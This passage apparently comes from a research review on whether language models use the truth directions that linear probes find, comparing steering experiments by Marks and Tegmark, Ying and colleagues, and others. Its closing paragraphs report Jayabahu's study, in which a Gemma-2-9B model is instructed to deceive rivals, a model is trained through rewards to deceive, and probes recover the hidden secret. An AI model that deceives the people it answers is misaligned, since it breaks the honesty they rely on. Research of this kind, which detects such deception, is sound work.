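Marks and Tegmark tested whether models use the directions that probes find. They gave Llama-2 models a prompt with two Spanish–English translations labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third to label. They then added a probe's direction to the activations at the end of the third translation, in the layers where their patching experiment had changed the model's answer.

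Let $D$ be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, averaged over many statements. $D^{+}$ is its value for true statements, $D^{-}$ its value for false ones, and $D^{-}_{*}$ its value for false ones after the intervention. The normalised indirect effect is

$$\mathrm{NIE} = \frac{D^{-}_{*} - D^{-}}{D^{+} - D^{-}}$$

Suppose that $D$ is 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and that the intervention raises $D$ for false statements to 0.45. It has then closed 1.05 of the 1.4-point gap, so the effect is 0.75. Subtracting the direction from true statements gives the corresponding score for making them look false.

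| Direction computed from | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| "Larger than" | Difference in means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
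| Likely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction computed from statements about city locations can make a model label a wrong translation TRUE with most of the confidence it has in a correct translation, even though none of these directions came from translations.

In the 13B model, adding the difference-in-means direction was far more effective than adding the logistic regression direction, although the two probes classified the translations about equally well. Part of that gap may arise because the shifts differed in size. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it raised the probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one. For the difference in means, this moves the average false activation all the way to the average true one. For logistic regression,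 it moves the activation only by the part of that distance that lies along the probe's weights.

If the two averages differ by (3, 4) and the probe points along (1, 0), the push is (3, 0). This push makes the probe score the average false statement as true but leaves the second number unchanged. If later layers use the second number, the label won't change. The logistic regression push is never longer than the difference in means, and is much shorter when the angle between the two directions is large. The scores of 0.13 and 0.19 therefore show that this push missed most of what determines the label, but a stronger push along the same direction might have done better. In the 70B model, the two methods were about equally effective.

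Size may also explain a result that Marks and Tegmark found surprising. Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made probes more accurate on translations but the difference-in-means direction much less effective in the 13B model. In that model, the two number datasets separate in roughly opposite directions, so averaging them gives a short vector. In the 70B model, they separate along the same direction, and combining them hardly changed the scores.

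### Why a direction for likely text also worked

Probes trained on merely likely text are poor at classifying truth in general, yet the difference-in-means direction computed from that text was about as effective as the one from the cities dataset at making false translations look true to the model.

Marks and Tegmark point to the strong correlation between truth and probability in the translations, but they still list the result as an open question. The correlation can explain the effect only if the model uses something like likelihood when it labels a translation. This is plausible because the toy model's truth signal comes from comparing an expected attribute with the actual one, and an improbable ending is a similar mismatch. A direction from "unexpected" to "expected" could then overlap with the one the model uses to label simple translations.

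If so, expectation may also explain part of the truth directions' effect. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the city direction was much better at making true statements look false in both models.

### Steering a model towards correct answers

Ying and colleagues tested whether truth directions help a model choose the right answer to a question. They used Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 short factual questions from a verified version of SimpleQA. They paired each correct answer $a^{+}$ with a wrong answer $a^{-}$ of the same type, such as another person's name, and calculated

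$$\mathrm{diff}(q) = \log P(a^{+}\mid q) - \log P(a^{-}\mid q)$$

They then added a direction to the output of the MLP in layer 15 and measured how much this difference changed. The 14 domain-specific directions raised it by 0.05 on average, though not all of them helped. The general direction lowered it by 0.07.

These effects are small. If the correct answer is ten times as probable as the wrong one, a change of +0.05 makes it 10.5 times as probable, and a change of −0.07 makes it 9.3 times. The effects were larger, at about +0.10 and −0.11, on the tenth of questions where the model already favoured the correct answer most strongly, and close to zero where it favoured the wrong answer. The helpful directions mostly made the wrong answer less probable, while the general direction made both answers more probable, and the wrong one more so. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their steering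 adjusts confidence without reliably changing answers.

One of their two explanations for the general direction's failure is that it mixes facts with sycophancy, while SimpleQA tests only facts. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm, which supports this explanation. Computing a general direction without the sycophancy data would be an easy way to check.

The other is that a probe can build a general direction by combining specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output. That may be true of the directions that separate probes find in each domain, but it can't be true of the specific directions in this experiment. The extraction procedure makes them perpendicular to the general direction, so no combination of them could produce it.

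The experiment covers one model and one layer, and because the effects are so small, a comparison with random directions matters a great deal. It also measures something different from Marks and Tegmark's test, in which the model had to label a complete statement. Ying and colleagues' model had to prefer an answer that it hadn't yet seen. A direction that marks statements as true can determine a label, but it doesn't supply the facts needed for an answer, such as who won a prize in 1987. The two results are therefore compatible, even though Marks and Tegmark's seems like strong evidence that models use a general truth direction and Ying and colleagues' seems like evidence that they don't.

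### Later interventions on labels and answers

More recent experiments show the same contrast between labelling and answering. Adarsh and colleagues steered four models with difference-in-means directions and counted how often the answer switched between true and false. In Llama-3.1-8B, every answer switched on seven of eight datasets, and 71% switched on the eighth. When the prompts included context, every answer switched on all eight. Mistral and SmolLM models gave similar results, but in Qwen3-4B the share that switched ranged from 11% to 100%.

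This was an easier test than Marks and Tegmark's. Each direction came from the same dataset as the test cases, and the reported figures are for the most effective layer and strength. The activations also came from just before the model answered, so the direction may partly encode that answer.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the best results came from multiplying a direction of length 1 by 10 or 15. Ying and colleagues used a multiplier of 2 on the same model. If their directions also had length 1, as their extraction procedure implies, their intervention was at least five times weaker, which may be one reason it changed so little.

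Attempts to improve answers have had mixed results. Cho and colleagues computed a correctness direction from 200 questions and tested it on 617 others. The total effect between the strongest push towards "incorrect" and the strongest push towards "correct" was 9.1 percentage points, while random and perpendicular directions had almost no effect. Five other models also responded more to the learned direction than to the controls. This is good evidence that the direction matters, but the 9.1 points include the harm done by pushing towards "incorrect".

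*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found no such effect. Pushing along its correctness direction changed only a few borderline answers, and pushing either way had much the same result, which suggests that the push disturbed the model rather than controlling its correctness. Pushing along a direction for refusing to answer did work. The paper explains that a model can always begin with a refusal, but a correct answer requires a specific fact, which no single direction can supply.

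A direction might still affect whether a model relies on a fact it has memorised. Ravfogel and colleagues added three times the difference in means at layer 11 of Llama-3-8B while the model completed sentences about languages. This tended to raise the probability of the correct language, even after false sentences had lowered it. The SimpleQA questions contain no misleading sentences, so Ying and colleagues' directions may have had little to restore.

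Jayabahu provides the clearest example of a direction that is better for detecting truth but has less effect on the output. In the game with allies and rivals, a probe trained on conversations with both recovered the secret value far more reliably than one trained only on conversations with allies. Jayabahu then added each probe's direction at layer 32 of a Gemma-2-9B model instructed to deceive rivals. When the secret was 1, the share of truthful answers to rivals ranged only from 37% to 52% with the better probe's direction, compared with 16% to 93% with the ally-only direction.

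That makes sense if the ally-only direction mostly reflects the answer the model is about to give. At layers 8 and 16, where the two directions were almost identical, they had similar effects. But every push had the same sign whatever the secret was, so pushing along either direction might just make the model more likely to answer "1".

Jayabahu also tried removing the better direction from a model that had learned through rewards to deceive. The model's behaviour didn't change, but this can't show whether it was using the information, because the deletion didn't fully remove it. A new probe still recovered the secret perfectly. Even after the removal of up to eight directions at layer 32, probes scored about 0.6, slightly above their score with shuffled labels.
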